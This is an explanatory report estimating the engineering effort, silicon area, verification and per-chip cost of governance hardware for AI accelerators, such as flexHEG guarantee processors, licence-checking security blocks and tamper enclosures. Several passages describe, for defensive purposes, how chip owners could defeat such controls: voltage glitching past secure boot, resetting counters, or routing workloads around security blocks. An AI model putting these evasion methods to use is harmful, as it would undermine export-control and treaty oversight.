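# What on-chip governance hardware would cost: engineering effort, silicon area and cost per AI chip

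## What would be added to an AI chip, and which costs would that create?

On-chip governance proposals would add circuits to AI chips to record, limit or prove how people use them. These chips, called accelerators, are processors sold with their own memory that do the enormous amounts of multiplication and addition behind an AI model. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful accelerators to China since October 2022, but the rules are hard to enforce once a chip has left the seller. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, describes a reported case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China.

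The same working paper outlines what circuits could do instead. A chip could answer timed signals from servers in known places, which would show roughly how far it is from them. Its fast links could be limited to connecting a set number of chips, so that nobody could combine exported chips into a machine large enough to train a leading model. Or the chip could stop working when its licence runs out. Other proposals are meant for international agreements, under which a developer would need to prove to a rival how much computation went into a model without handing over the model.

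A governance block is any circuit, on or beside an accelerator, that does work of this kind. Its cost depends a good deal on where it sits. A die is a single piece of silicon with circuits on it, and a package holds the dies together and connects them to a circuit board. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, contains one logic die and five stacks of memory, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP) guide to Nvidia's chips. Engineers could put a governance block on the main die, on a small separate die inside the package (a chiplet), on the board, or around the whole assembly.

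### The kinds of governance block

The smallest self-contained addition is a root of trust, a secure processor that stores cryptographic keys and checks that the chip runs only authorised firmware (the low-level software that operates the hardware). It can also sign statements about the chip's condition for a remote party to check. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes that every high-performance data-centre AI chip include a hardened module of this type, which could stop the chip if its firmware or licence is out of date.

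A guarantee processor would read data such as the accelerator's memory, instructions or network traffic, check the workload against agreed rules, and issue a signed certificate that reveals only whether the workload complies. It comes from the flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) proposal, which Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out for ARIA, a British research funding agency, in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In the most demanding version, called an interlock, the processor sits on the data path. Under the early *flex HEGs memo* (2024), instructions would have to pass through it before the main processor could load them. Petrie and Aarne would also like it to be fast enough to redo a sample of the accelerator's arithmetic, which would make it much bigger than a root of trust.

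Usage counters tally arithmetic operations, memory transfers or traffic between chips. To be useful for governance, they must resist resetting and keep their totals when the chip loses power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes two ways to do this. A chip can burn one fuse for each increment, which works for rare events such as licence renewals. For totals that change quickly, it can copy the count to flash memory every hour or so, with a capacitor that stores enough energy for a last copy if the power fails.

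*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes enforcing licences with thousands of security blocks spread across each die. Each block controls a small but necessary operation, such as routing packets of data left or right. The block generates a random number and sends it out, the licensing authority signs it, and the block checks the signature against a public key wired permanently into the silicon. A valid signature adds to the block's allowance. Each operation uses up some of that allowance, and the operation stops when none is left. To get around the licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

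Encryption engines scramble data as it leaves the chip and unscramble data as it comes in. Only chips with the right key can read the traffic, so whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can work together.

The remaining additions, tamper sensors and secure enclosures, protect against physical attack. Some sensors measure the electrical resistance of a fine conductive mesh, which changes if somebody drills through it. Others detect lasers, radiation or abnormal voltages. If they detect an attack, the chip can erase its keys or destroy itself. The sensors protect the secure enclosure, a barrier that can surround one chip, a server tray or a whole rack. Some enclosures only show an inspector that somebody has opened them. All enclosures have to let heat out, which for Nvidia's B200 is up to 1,200 watts per chip.

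### What current AI chips already contain

Few of these functions would have to be built from scratch. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already have many of the necessary features, and that some firms sell "operating licenses" that let them switch off certain chip functions remotely. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip from which Nvidia's accelerators descend) contains 10 to 40 small control processors. One group of these, the GPU System Processor, can access everything on the chip, including the memory controllers.

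Secure boot and rollback protection for firmware are also common. At start-up, a chip with secure boot loads only firmware that has the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. Rollback protection blocks old versions, which may have known vulnerabilities. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the host computer, which adds some delay, and the network cards that link accelerators across a data centre often have their own fast encryption hardware.

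The H100 also has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on its main links, according to a finding by the research organisation RAND cited in Ansari (2026), *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Operators use such counters routinely. For example, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, took energy readings every minute for four weeks from 52 machines with four H100s each.

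All this hardware serves owners who want their chips to work properly, but the owner of a chip with a governance block may want to cheat. According to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the H100's counters, and the chip has no sealed log. On a chip without the right defences, an attacker can get false firmware past secure boot by briefly disturbing the supply voltage during the signature check. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim that its confidential-computing mode, which shields a customer's data while the chip processes it, withstands sophisticated physical tampering.

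Reusing existing hardware therefore costs less but provides weaker security. Petrie argued in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) that existing chips with common security features could support licensing through a firmware update within a year, with no new silicon. In a later paper on security blocks, he acknowledged that a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point could defeat the firmware. Ansari similarly finds that adapting existing counters is the cheapest of three designs and the weakest against a determined adversary. CNAS expected that closing most of the functional gaps would take moderate effort and that physical hardening would be the main difficulty. Estimates that assume reuse and estimates that assume hardened new circuits cover different products, even when they use the same name.

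### From design to packaged chip

Engineers write a new circuit in a hardware description language, code that software tools convert into a layout of transistors and wires. Instead of writing all of it themselves, they can use intellectual property (IP) blocks, which are ready-made circuit designs that a firm can license, or take from an open-source project, and place in many different chips. Petrie points out that modern chips use many IP blocks from outside suppliers, so adding one more would be standard procedure. The host chip's engineers must still connect the block to power, clock signals and data. They must also make sure it does not slow the circuits around it, so Petrie would put security blocks where signals have time to spare.

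A circuit's size can be given in square millimetres or in gate equivalents. Its area depends on the process node, or generation of chip manufacturing, because newer nodes such as 4 nm fit far more transistors into a given area than older ones such as 40 nm. Areas measured on different nodes must therefore be converted before they can be compared. This conversion is rough for anything other than plain logic, since memory cells, fuses and sensors shrink less from one node to the next. Gate equivalents avoid part of this problem by measuring size in simple logic gates of about four transistors each, so a circuit of 10,000 gate equivalents has about 40,000 transistors on any node.

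Verification, which means checking that the design does what it should, begins while the design is still code and continues on finished silicon. For a governance block, it also covers what a skilled attacker could do with the chip in a lab, which ordinary verification does not.

At tape-out, the designers send the finished layout to the factory, which makes a set of masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the chip. Masks for an advanced node are expensive even if few chips are made. A governance block on the main die shares the masks the accelerator already needs, while a separate chiplet needs its own set. A fault in either may force a respin, a second manufacturing run to correct the first.

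Factories make many chips at once on round silicon wafers, which the factory or a contractor then tests and cuts into dies. Yield is the share of dies that work. Packaging joins the good dies to their memory, so a fault found only afterwards wastes the memory too. Chips with governance blocks need further steps at this stage. Each chip may need its own secret key, ideally generated on the chip, and O'Gara and colleagues propose keeping the matching public key in a registry. Each enclosure also has to be fitted and sealed.

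The choice of components can shift costs from one stage to another. For example, leading-edge logic processes generally do not offer flash memory on the same die, so a counter that relies on flash will probably need an extra chip in the package or on the board.

### The cost of a governance block

One-off engineering cost covers design, verification and masks, which the firm pays for once however many chips it sells. Unit cost is what it takes to make one more chip. Putting both on a per-chip basis gives the identity behind every comparison that follows:

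**added cost per chip = (one-off engineering cost ÷ chips sold) + (extra silicon area × cost per unit of area) + extra parts and assembly + value of lost performance or yield**

To illustrate the cost terms, suppose an accelerator costs $2,000 to make and sells for $10,000, and its maker sells a million of them. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Term | Invented figures | Added cost per chip |
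|---|---|---|
| One-off engineering | $60 million ÷ 1,000,000 chips | $60 |
| Silicon area | 4 mm² × $0.50 per mm² | $2 |
| Parts and assembly | sensors and seal, $25, plus $15 to fit them | $40 |
| Lost performance | 0.5% of the $10,000 price | $50 |
| Lost yield | 1 chip in 1,000 fails because of the block, × $2,000 | $2 |
| **Total** | | **$154** |

The one-off engineering cost per chip is the most sensitive to scale. If the maker sold only 20,000 chips, engineering would come to $3,000 per chip and the total to $3,094, even with the same hardware. A shared IP block reduces this cost because several firms can spread the design cost over all their chips, although each still pays for its own integration.

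A small governance block may take up a trivial amount of area. But the largest accelerator dies are already close to the maximum size that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so they have no spare room and a governance block would displace something useful. An estimate for such a die should count the lost performance but not the price of the silicon as well, because that would count the same space twice.

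Lost performance is also the hardest cost to estimate. A chip that runs half a per cent slower won't necessarily sell for half a per cent less, because customers whose work doesn't use the slowed part of the chip lose nothing. The cost of lower yield depends largely on the market. A failed chip costs its maker $2,000 when supply is ample and closer to $10,000 when demand exceeds supply.

The identity measures added cost relative to the chip the firm would have sold anyway, and that baseline can change. Petrie and Aarne expect industry to develop tamper resistance to protect the trained models that run on the chips. If it does, only the cost of going beyond commercial security should count as a governance cost. The identity also leaves out costs that someone must bear after the sale, such as licence servers, inspections and harder repairs to machines in sealed boxes. O'Gara and colleagues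 warn that even rare false alarms could disrupt a training run across thousands of chips.

Each kind of block loads the identity differently. The cost terms in this table are inferences from the designs above.

| Governance block | Nearest thing on current hardware | Where most of its cost would probably fall |
|---|---|---|
| Root of trust | Secure boot, embedded control processors | Verification and hardening |
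| Guarantee processor | Control processors; programmable network cards | One-off engineering; area or a separate chip |
| Usage counters | Performance counters | Protection against resetting |
| Security blocks | Licence-locked features on some chips | Integration across the die; verification |
| Encryption engines | Encryption of host and network traffic | Area, power and delay |
| Tamper sensors | Tamper detection in commercial security modules | Parts and assembly |
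| Secure enclosure | Sealed commercial security modules | Parts, assembly, cooling and repairs |

### Who has published estimates

Ansari criticizes policy proposals for invoking on-chip metering and hardware kill switches without assessing whether anyone can build them or what they would cost. Existing estimates come from a small circle of sources and measure different things. CNAS, for instance, estimates that the work would take leading firms 18 months to four years. That is calendar time, which cannot be used in the identity without the number of engineers.

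Most of the other estimates come from inventors of particular designs. Petrie counts the transistors in his security blocks and expresses them as a share of an H100, though nobody had manufactured the circuit in that form. Petrie and Aarne estimate the person-years (one person's work for one year) needed for each part of flexHEG. They also offer a rough guess that a cost increase of 1–2% might be the threshold for a significant burden in typical cases, but that concerns what buyers would tolerate, not what the hardware would cost. Inventors know their designs best, but they also have an interest in showing that they are affordable.

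Hardware engineers also publish gate counts and areas for cryptographic circuits, often on old process nodes and without an accelerator around them. These figures have the firmest basis, but each usually covers a single component. Petrie's transistor count relies on one of them, for a published circuit that checks signatures. The academic specialists who joined O'Gara's study said only that it was plausible that the new features would not raise the cost of an already expensive chip by a large percentage.

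Repetition can make this evidence look more extensive than it is. Ansari's survey restates Petrie's area figure and CNAS's timeline, so when either number appears in several places, it usually comes from one estimate.

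## How many engineers and years would the design take?

The one-off engineering cost of a governance block depends mostly on how many engineers it needs and for how long. Petrie and Aarne estimated both in their April 2025 flexHEG paper, which ends with a roadmap for a "third-party" effort, meaning a team outside the chipmakers. They put the budget at $10 million to $100 million and split the work into four projects, each with an estimate in person-years.

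They call the plan an initial recommendation and expect it to change as the team learns more. For the hardware projects, they don't break the numbers down by task or compare them with an earlier chip. The numbers are informed guesses by two people who know the design well.

### The flexHEG estimate, project by project

| Project | Work | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Adapt existing methods to data-centre accelerators | 2–10 |
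| Guarantee processor | Analyse existing processors | 2–4 |
| | Design an open-source IP block | 10–40 |
| Workload description | Create a description language and a checking system | about 20 |
| | Build tools that translate accelerator code into it | about 4 |
| Automated rule checks | Basic rules | 4 |
| | More sophisticated rules | 10 or more |
| **Hardware only** (own sum) | 2 + 2 + 10 to 10 + 4 + 40 | **14–54** |
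| **All projects** (own sum) | 14 + 24 + 4 to 54 + 24 + 14 | **42–92 or more** |

The enclosure project is small because it would mostly reuse existing technology. The team would study how data centres handle physical security and repairs, survey seals, locks and camera systems, and test the promising ones in realistic conditions. Ideally, outside specialists would then try to defeat the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne want something usable within one to three years. Their estimate covers an enclosure that shows tampering. They give no figure for one that disables the chip when a state attacks it, which could become a separate project.

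Most of the hardware effort goes into the guarantee processor. The team would first look at network interface controllers (NICs), which connect accelerators to the data-centre network. Products such as Nvidia's ConnectX or Amazon's Nitro might do the job with new firmware. The team would then design a new block. It should keep pace with one of the 192 processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, resist attacks that disturb its voltage, and hold months of logs. If it sits in a NIC, it should also encrypt traffic at 800 or 1,600 gigabits per second, or securely control separate hardware that does.

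Some of these requirements are negotiable, which probably explains part of the spread between 10 and 40 person-years. For example, Petrie and Aarne would accept a slower processor. The basic architecture was also unsettled until recently. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) listed eleven open research questions. One was which processor to use, and whether there was any good reason not to use three reprogrammable chips that vote on each result.

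The rest of the plan is software. To check a workload against rules, a guarantee processor needs a reliable record of what the accelerator is doing. Petrie and Aarne want that record to be a compute graph, which lists each calculation and each transfer of data between chips. The language for these records has to be precise enough for the processor to test a claimed calculation, for instance by redoing a random sample. It also has to cover the many ways developers use accelerators, without being so flexible that nobody can analyse the logs.

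Once those records exist, the team can write rules that use them. Simple rules would count the linked accelerators or the operations that contributed to an output. More complex rules would detect whether a chip is training a model, or whether a developer ran its evaluations properly. The team could start on the rules before the log format is final by using the compute graphs that AI software already produces.

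Software makes up 28 of the 42 person-years at the low end and 38 of the 92 at the high end. A security block that only checks licences would avoid most of this work because it doesn't need a description of the workload. If compute graphs prove too hard for flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne say the team could keep the same processor and enclosure and use software that tries to classify ordinary workloads as they run.

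The design would take 42 person-years only if every project came in at its lowest figure and the team skipped the advanced rules. The upper total uses the highest figure for each project, but the work could exceed it because the estimate for advanced rules has no upper limit.

### What the budget would buy

Petrie and Aarne do not give a cost per person-year. Dividing their budget by the summed effort gives two very different answers:

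- smallest budget and least work: $10 million ÷ 42 person-years ≈ $238,000 per person-year
- largest budget and most work: $100 million ÷ 92 person-years ≈ $1.09 million per person-year

Matching the ends in this way is itself an assumption, since the two authors never say that the ranges correspond.

The budget has to pay for more than staff, because Petrie and Aarne want the team to manufacture the block and test it, with attack testing if possible. If an engineer costs $400,000 a year, including overheads and design software (an illustrative assumption), the smallest plan would cost 42 × $400,000 = $16.8 million in staff alone, well over the minimum budget. The largest would cost 92 × $400,000 = $36.8 million, which leaves about $63 million for manufacturing, equipment, outside testing and unforeseen problems.

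A $10 million programme would therefore probably deliver only part of the roadmap. That fits the advice to start each project small and then expand the ones that need more attention or could best use more people. The top of the range looks more realistic for a system intended for deployment.

On the same assumption, staff for the hardware projects would cost between $5.6 million for 14 person-years and $21.6 million for 54. These sums are modest for an industry that sells accelerators in very large numbers. Even $100 million, spread over a million chips, is only $100 a chip. The work the estimate leaves out matters more than where the true figure falls in the range.

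### What the person-years leave out

The largest omission is integration. In the final stage Petrie and Aarne describe, the team would put the processor inside the enclosure, run the compute-graph software on it, and get leading developers' workloads to run efficiently on the combined system. Further attack testing, user trials and standards for judging other parties' designs would follow. Petrie and Aarne give no person-years for any of this, and they name ease of integration as the plan's main uncertainty.

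The estimate also assumes that the flexHEG team would build on existing work. Petrie and Aarne suggest starting from an open-source design such as OpenTitan, a root of trust that anyone can inspect and reuse. According to Ansari, they also recommend Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. The team would get the design and testing behind these projects for little or nothing, so the 10 to 40 person-years do not include that work. A chipmaker that developed an equivalent block alone would have to pay for it too.

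A guarantee processor must also do much more than a root of trust, and the more the team has to add, the less work it saves by starting from an existing design.

### Why integration is a different job

An outside team can set its own requirements, publish its design and build prototypes on reprogrammable hardware without affecting any product. But fitting the same block into a flagship accelerator means changing a chip whose internal design is proprietary. Petrie and Aarne expect this to need significant help from the manufacturer and years of preparation for each type of accelerator.

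Outsiders depend on the chipmaker for access to memory. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read its accelerators' memory directly, so an outside guarantee processor could in principle sit in a spare server slot and monitor the workload. But Nvidia's confidential-computing mode currently blocks that access, and Nvidia might have to change the mode before the processor could work with it. A sophisticated attacker might also be able to fake the data on its way to the slot.

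Petrie and Aarne therefore consider the NIC the most promising component for outsiders to modify. A block developed for the NIC could later move to other parts of the system. Deployment in large data centres would still need substantial cooperation from accelerator designers or data-centre operators. Changing a more peripheral part, such as the small controller that monitors a server, would require less cooperation but give weaker security and fewer capabilities.

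Performance is another problem, especially for the interlock design. Ansari notes that the published literature does not yet address how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through the guarantee processor. An outside team can measure this loss on a prototype, but only the chipmaker can determine it for an accelerator that is still in design.

Integration effort also grows with the number of accelerators, even when firms share a block:

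**total effort = design of the shared block + (number of accelerator designs × integration effort per design)**

Suppose designing the block takes 25 person-years, the middle of Petrie and Aarne's range, and each integration takes 15, a figure invented for this example. One accelerator would then need 25 + 15 = 40 person-years. Putting the same block in six accelerators from different firms would take 25 + (6 × 15) = 115, and each new generation would require repeating part of the integration work.

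CNAS divides the work differently from Petrie and Aarne. It expects the firms that build and sell AI chips to do the large majority of the research and development. Outsiders would contribute mainly where the whole industry benefits from a common standard. For example, academic and commercial security labs could develop tamper-proof enclosures. CNAS proposes that the chip firms fund their own share of the work. In return, the US Department of Commerce would make commitments about future access to export markets to firms that add the required security features.

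The flexHEG figures thus leave out most of the engineers CNAS refers to. CNAS gives no headcount for them, so the two estimates can't be added together.

### Estimates in calendar time

CNAS's figure of 18 months to four years is for hardware security, which it considers the main difficulty. The defences needed depend on how hostile the chip's owner is, and CNAS considers three cases: an owner who is barely hostile, one who may cheat in secret, and one who attacks openly.

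It also proposes doing the work in stages, starting with firmware updates, which could come quickly, followed by chips that show tampering to an inspector and eventually chips that can resist tampering without regular inspection. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting post, draws on a table in the full CNAS report and estimates that fully tamper-proof hardware would take four to eight years from early 2026. The post also notes that the CNAS report contains no cost estimates and appears to assume that chip companies would lead the work, which they have not done so far for tamper protection.

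The two CNAS figures are compatible if the shorter one does not cover full protection against a state. CNAS's summary makes this unclear, because it mentions tamper-proofing alongside tamper-evidence when it gives the shorter figure. For a chip that could safely go to a hostile buyer, the longer figure is probably more appropriate than 18 months. O'Gara and colleagues treat protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open challenge.

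Other time estimates fall in a similar range. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates trusted execution environments on AI chips, protected areas where only approved programs can run, as moderately feasible within one to four years. The H100's confidential-computing mode provides one for single-chip use, but there are doubts about its resistance to attack, so new chips may be necessary. For flexHEG, Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They add that Nvidia does not publish its design schedules, but that some sources say a major architectural change takes three years from design to release.

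| Source | What would be ready | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) | Licensing by firmware on existing chips | Within a year |
| CNAS | Hardened security features, developed by leading firms | 18 months–4 years |
| *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, citing CNAS | Fully tamper-proof chips | 4–8 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | Trusted execution environments | 1–4 years |
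| Petrie and Aarne | FlexHEG by firmware or retrofit, if integration is easy | 2–4 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Changes to all leading accelerator designs | 1–4 years |

The agreement between the estimates in this table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources are connected and none of the estimates comes from a chipmaker that has planned the work. Onni Aarne is an author of both the CNAS report and the flexHEG paper, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists the CNAS report as previous work on its mechanism.

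A shortage of engineers is unlikely to explain a four-year schedule. If the hardware projects needed 14 person-years, the low flexHEG figure, three or four engineers could finish them in that time. At 54 person-years, finishing in 18 months would take 36 engineers, which is still a small team for a leading chip firm. Product cycles and security testing are likelier causes. Nvidia introduces a new data-centre architecture about every one to two years, according to the forecasting post, and a block that isn't ready when the design closes has to wait for the next design.

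A finished design also takes time to have its full effect, because older chips without it remain in use. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Adding one to four years for the design change gives 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the manufacturer starts work. If the growth in computing power slowed, old chips would stay useful for longer. Ansari reports a similar total from CNAS, with 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in all.

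These figures make the flexHEG timetable look very tight. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the second half of the decade. If a manufacturer had started on integrated hardware when their paper appeared in April 2025, its new chips would have been displacing older ones at the end of 2028, by the shortest estimate. Only retrofitting or a firmware update, which would take two to four years, could have met the goal. A manufacturer that started on integrated hardware in October 2026 would reach the same stage between mid-2030 and late 2034.

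### Progress since 2024

An early flexHEG memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), offers a small test of these forecasts. In August 2024, it set a goal of "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, provided there was a consolidated research effort. It placed the component technologies between levels 2 and 6 on a standard readiness scale that runs to 9, and aimed to have all of them at level 7 or above by the end.

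The funding that followed was far below the later budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute gave flexHEG projects about $4 million in November 2024, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month. Petrie and colleagues had described a proof of concept built from off-the-shelf components for under $5,000 a unit, mostly for the AI processor, but did not intend it to meet the full security requirements. The forecasting post found no active flexHEG projects when it was written and concluded that progress had stalled, though a few start-ups were still working on tamper protection.

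In April 2026, Ansari still placed on-chip metering, a category that includes flexHEG, at readiness levels 2 to 3, meaning it was plausible but had no working prototype. That rating is hard to reconcile with the 2024 demonstration unless a prototype counts only if it is secure enough for governance. By either standard, the work was well short of level 7.

This delay is weak evidence of how hard the engineering is, because at the implied rates of $238,000 to $1.09 million per person-year, $4 million pays for between 4 and 17 person-years, compared with the 42 or more in the roadmap. The delay does suggest that time estimates for governance blocks should start from the day somebody funds a full team, which no chipmaker has publicly committed to do.

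## How much do verification, certification and failed first silicon add?

Petrie and Aarne estimate that designing the guarantee processor's IP block would take 10 to 40 person-years, but they give no separate figure for testing it. In most chip projects, verification takes at least as much effort as design. A governance block probably needs more verification than an ordinary circuit of the same size, because a flaw could allow cheating or shut down the chip of an owner who has done nothing wrong.

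### What engineers have to test

Most verification happens in simulation, where engineers run the design code in software, feed it inputs and compare the results with the specification. lowRISC's *Ibex Inside* describes this process for Ibex, the small processor core in OpenTitan. The engineers run randomly generated programs on the simulated core and on a reference simulator, then compare the outputs and every access to data memory. They write other tests by hand for situations that random programs rarely reach, and rerun the tests every night to catch changes that break something.

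Coverage measures how much of a design the tests have reached. According to OpenTitan's *Design Verification Data*, code coverage is the share of the design code that the simulation has executed, and toggle coverage tracks whether signals have switched between high and low. Functional coverage measures how many of the features and situations on a list written by the engineers have been tested. A block can reach 100% functional coverage and still have a flaw in a situation nobody thought to list.

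Formal verification can find some of those flaws. A software tool tries to prove that a statement about the circuit holds for every possible sequence of inputs. For a security block, the statement might be that the usage allowance never rises unless the block has just accepted a valid signature on its current random number. That number has 128 bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to simulate. Proofs get harder as circuits grow, and Petrie recommends minimal designs with formal verification to remove logical flaws. But a proof covers only the statements the engineers wrote, and it usually assumes that the transistors behave normally.

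An attacker can make a chip behave abnormally by disturbing its voltage or firing a laser at it. In fault-injection tests, engineers do the same to see whether the chip skips a security step. OpenTitan runs two copies of its Ibex processor core in lockstep, so that a fault in one copy shows up as a disagreement. Engineers can also look for weak points before manufacture, as in *SYNFI* (2022), a fault analysis of OpenTitan's design. *SYNFI* points out that attackers can study an open-source design too, which makes rigorous checks of the countermeasures more important.

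Side-channel tests look for secrets that leak through timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions. A block's design determines how many of these tests it needs. Petrie's main security block stores only a public key, so an attacker has no secret to extract. His variant with symmetric encryption stores a secret key in each block, so it would need side-channel testing.

The remaining tests protect honest owners. Petrie acknowledges that flaws in security blocks could stop legitimate use, and he expects chipmakers to manage this risk as they do for other IP blocks. With so many blocks on a chip, each has to be extremely reliable. Suppose a chip has 10,000 of them, each has a one-in-a-million chance (an invented figure) of failing during the chip's life, and a single failure is enough to corrupt results. Then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1% of chips would fail, or about 1,000 in a cluster of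 100,000.

Tests also have to cover ordinary failures, such as a chip restarting during a network outage. In Petrie's design, the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. He suggests licences that last for days so that owners can get through an outage, but a chip that restarts during one would need a new licence before it could work. Its owner would then depend on the emergency channels Petrie also proposes.

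### What is public about real security hardware

OpenTitan has a detailed public record of its verification work. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports functional and code coverage above 90%, both for individual blocks and for the complete chip, Earl Grey. More than 40,000 tests run every night. The project took seven years, and more than 275 people contributed to the code. These figures do not show how many person-years the project took, because a contributor might have fixed one line or worked full time for years.

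According to OpenTitan's published timeline, the team froze the design code in June 2023, taped out in November 2023 and had validated silicon in February 2024. Production began in February 2025, and the chip shipped in Chromebooks in March 2026, 33 months after the freeze.

The team also changed the chip between the first tape-out and the production version. *Earlgrey PROD M2*, release notes by the developer andreaskurth, lists changes that saved area and simplified memory scrambling. Security hardening and verification still had to be done at that point. Blocks without major changes had already reached a higher level of sign-off than the rest, which shows that a team can save work by leaving a verified block alone.

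Google says Caliptra's developers are adapting some of OpenTitan's blocks. Caliptra is more like an on-die governance block than Earl Grey is, because chip designers can build it into large data-centre chips. They can reuse the tests for the adapted blocks but still have to check any changes they make and every connection to the new chip.

Petrie and Aarne write that the security logic on the small control processors in Nvidia's GPUs "appears to be formally verified". If so, Nvidia already has people and tools for such proofs and could use them to verify a governance function that runs on those processors. Outsiders would still have to trust Nvidia's proofs unless they could compare them with the proprietary code and hardware.

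### What a certificate would cover

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, which store keys and encrypt data. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar certification process for the guarantee processor. Common Criteria is an international scheme in which a laboratory evaluates a product against written security claims. Either certification could suit a root of trust that only stores keys and checks firmware.

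Other governance uses would need more testing, partly because the attacker could be a state. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that only four devices held the highest FIPS 140 rating, and were unsure whether even these would withstand an attack by a state. Export licensing for chips in hostile hands would therefore need tests beyond the standard.

In treaty verification, a government may not trust a certificate from a rival's laboratory. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

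Certifying the security block also does not show that the accelerator always uses it. Petrie describes an attack in which the owner rewrites a workload to use only the parts of the chip that no security block controls. To rule this out, auditors would have to examine the layout of the whole accelerator and confirm that several blocks control every path. FlexHEG is also meant to accept new rules after the chips are in use, so each substantial update could require another review.

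Petrie and Aarne budgeted no time or money for certification in their guarantee processor project. Every $1 million spent on laboratory fees and preparation would add $1 per chip if spread over a million chips, or $50 if spread over 20,000.

### How much effort verification takes in ordinary projects

The most widely used figures come from surveys that Wilson Research Group conducts for Siemens, which sells verification software and so has an interest in showing that verification is hard. The 2026 survey had 604 participants, 320 working on manufactured chips and 284 on reprogrammable ones. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* reports that verification took roughly half of project time and that most projects were behind schedule.

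Harry Foster, the Siemens scientist who writes up the surveys, gives a higher figure for effort. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* (September 2025), he says that 60–70% of engineering effort "belongs in verification". That is partly advice, but staffing data support it. In Siemens' *Part 8*, on the 2022 survey, he reported about one verification engineer per design engineer, and sometimes five on processor projects. Design engineers also spent 49% of their own time on verification. For one engineer of each kind, verification would take (1 + 0.49) ÷ 2 ≈ 75% of their combined time, if the verification engineer does nothing else.

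These averages apply only loosely to a governance block. Foster notes that projects with little verification typically reuse already verified blocks, while projects with a lot tend to have many new ones. One reason is that new code has many bugs. SemiWiki's report on a talk by Foster gives a rule of thumb of 15 to 50 per 1,000 new lines, so a block with 10,000 new lines would start with 150 to 500. Debugging took 47% of verification time in the 2022 survey, and Foster warns that it is hard to predict, so an estimate of person-years made before the code exists could easily be too low.

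A licence-checking security block has little new logic, and a team could formally verify much of it. Its verification should cost less than average, apart from the work of fitting thousands of copies into the accelerator. A guarantee processor needs its own software, fast encryption and access to the accelerator's memory, so verifying it will probably cost the average or more.

### How often first silicon fails

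In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Foster reports that only 5% of respondents working on manufactured chips had first-silicon success, meaning that the chip could go into production without a respin. That is about 16 people if all 320 answered. The figure was 14.4% in 2024, when the survey had 597 participants, which Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* called the lowest in two decades. SemiWiki gives 24% for 2022. In 2024, however, Siemens changed how it recruited participants, and Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* cautions against comparing exact values from before and after the change.

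Foster does not attribute the decline to any single cause. Logic errors are still a major source of respins, but firmware, security, power and timing also contribute. Clarke reports in *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* that projects using formal verification had fewer respins in 2024, though those projects may also have had better teams.

None of the surveys give the failure rate of a single block. A rough estimate can treat a chip as 100 equally risky parts that fail independently. If 5% of chips work first time, each part works with a probability of 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 97%. A governance block as risky as one of these parts would add a 3% chance of a fault. If connecting it to the compute logic added as much risk as ten parts, the chance would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%.

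Real faults are not independent, so the calculation is least reliable for a block with many connections. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* warns that a product can fail even when each block is correct, coverage is complete and the formal proofs pass. The problem may appear only when hardware, firmware and workloads run together on finished silicon.

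### What a respin costs, and where the block sits

Foster puts the price of a mask set for a 3 nm chip at tens of millions of dollars. At an illustrative $30 million, a full respin would cost $30 per chip over a million chips and $1,500 over 20,000. Allowing for the chance of a fault gives much smaller sums:

- block as risky as one part: 3% × $30 million = $0.9 million, or $0.90 per chip over a million chips
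- block as risky as ten parts: 26% × $30 million = $7.8 million, or $7.80 per chip

Both sums are probably too high as estimates of mask costs alone. Most chips need a respin anyway, and engineers can fix the governance block in the same respin if they find its fault in time. Some fixes also need new masks for only the wiring layers.

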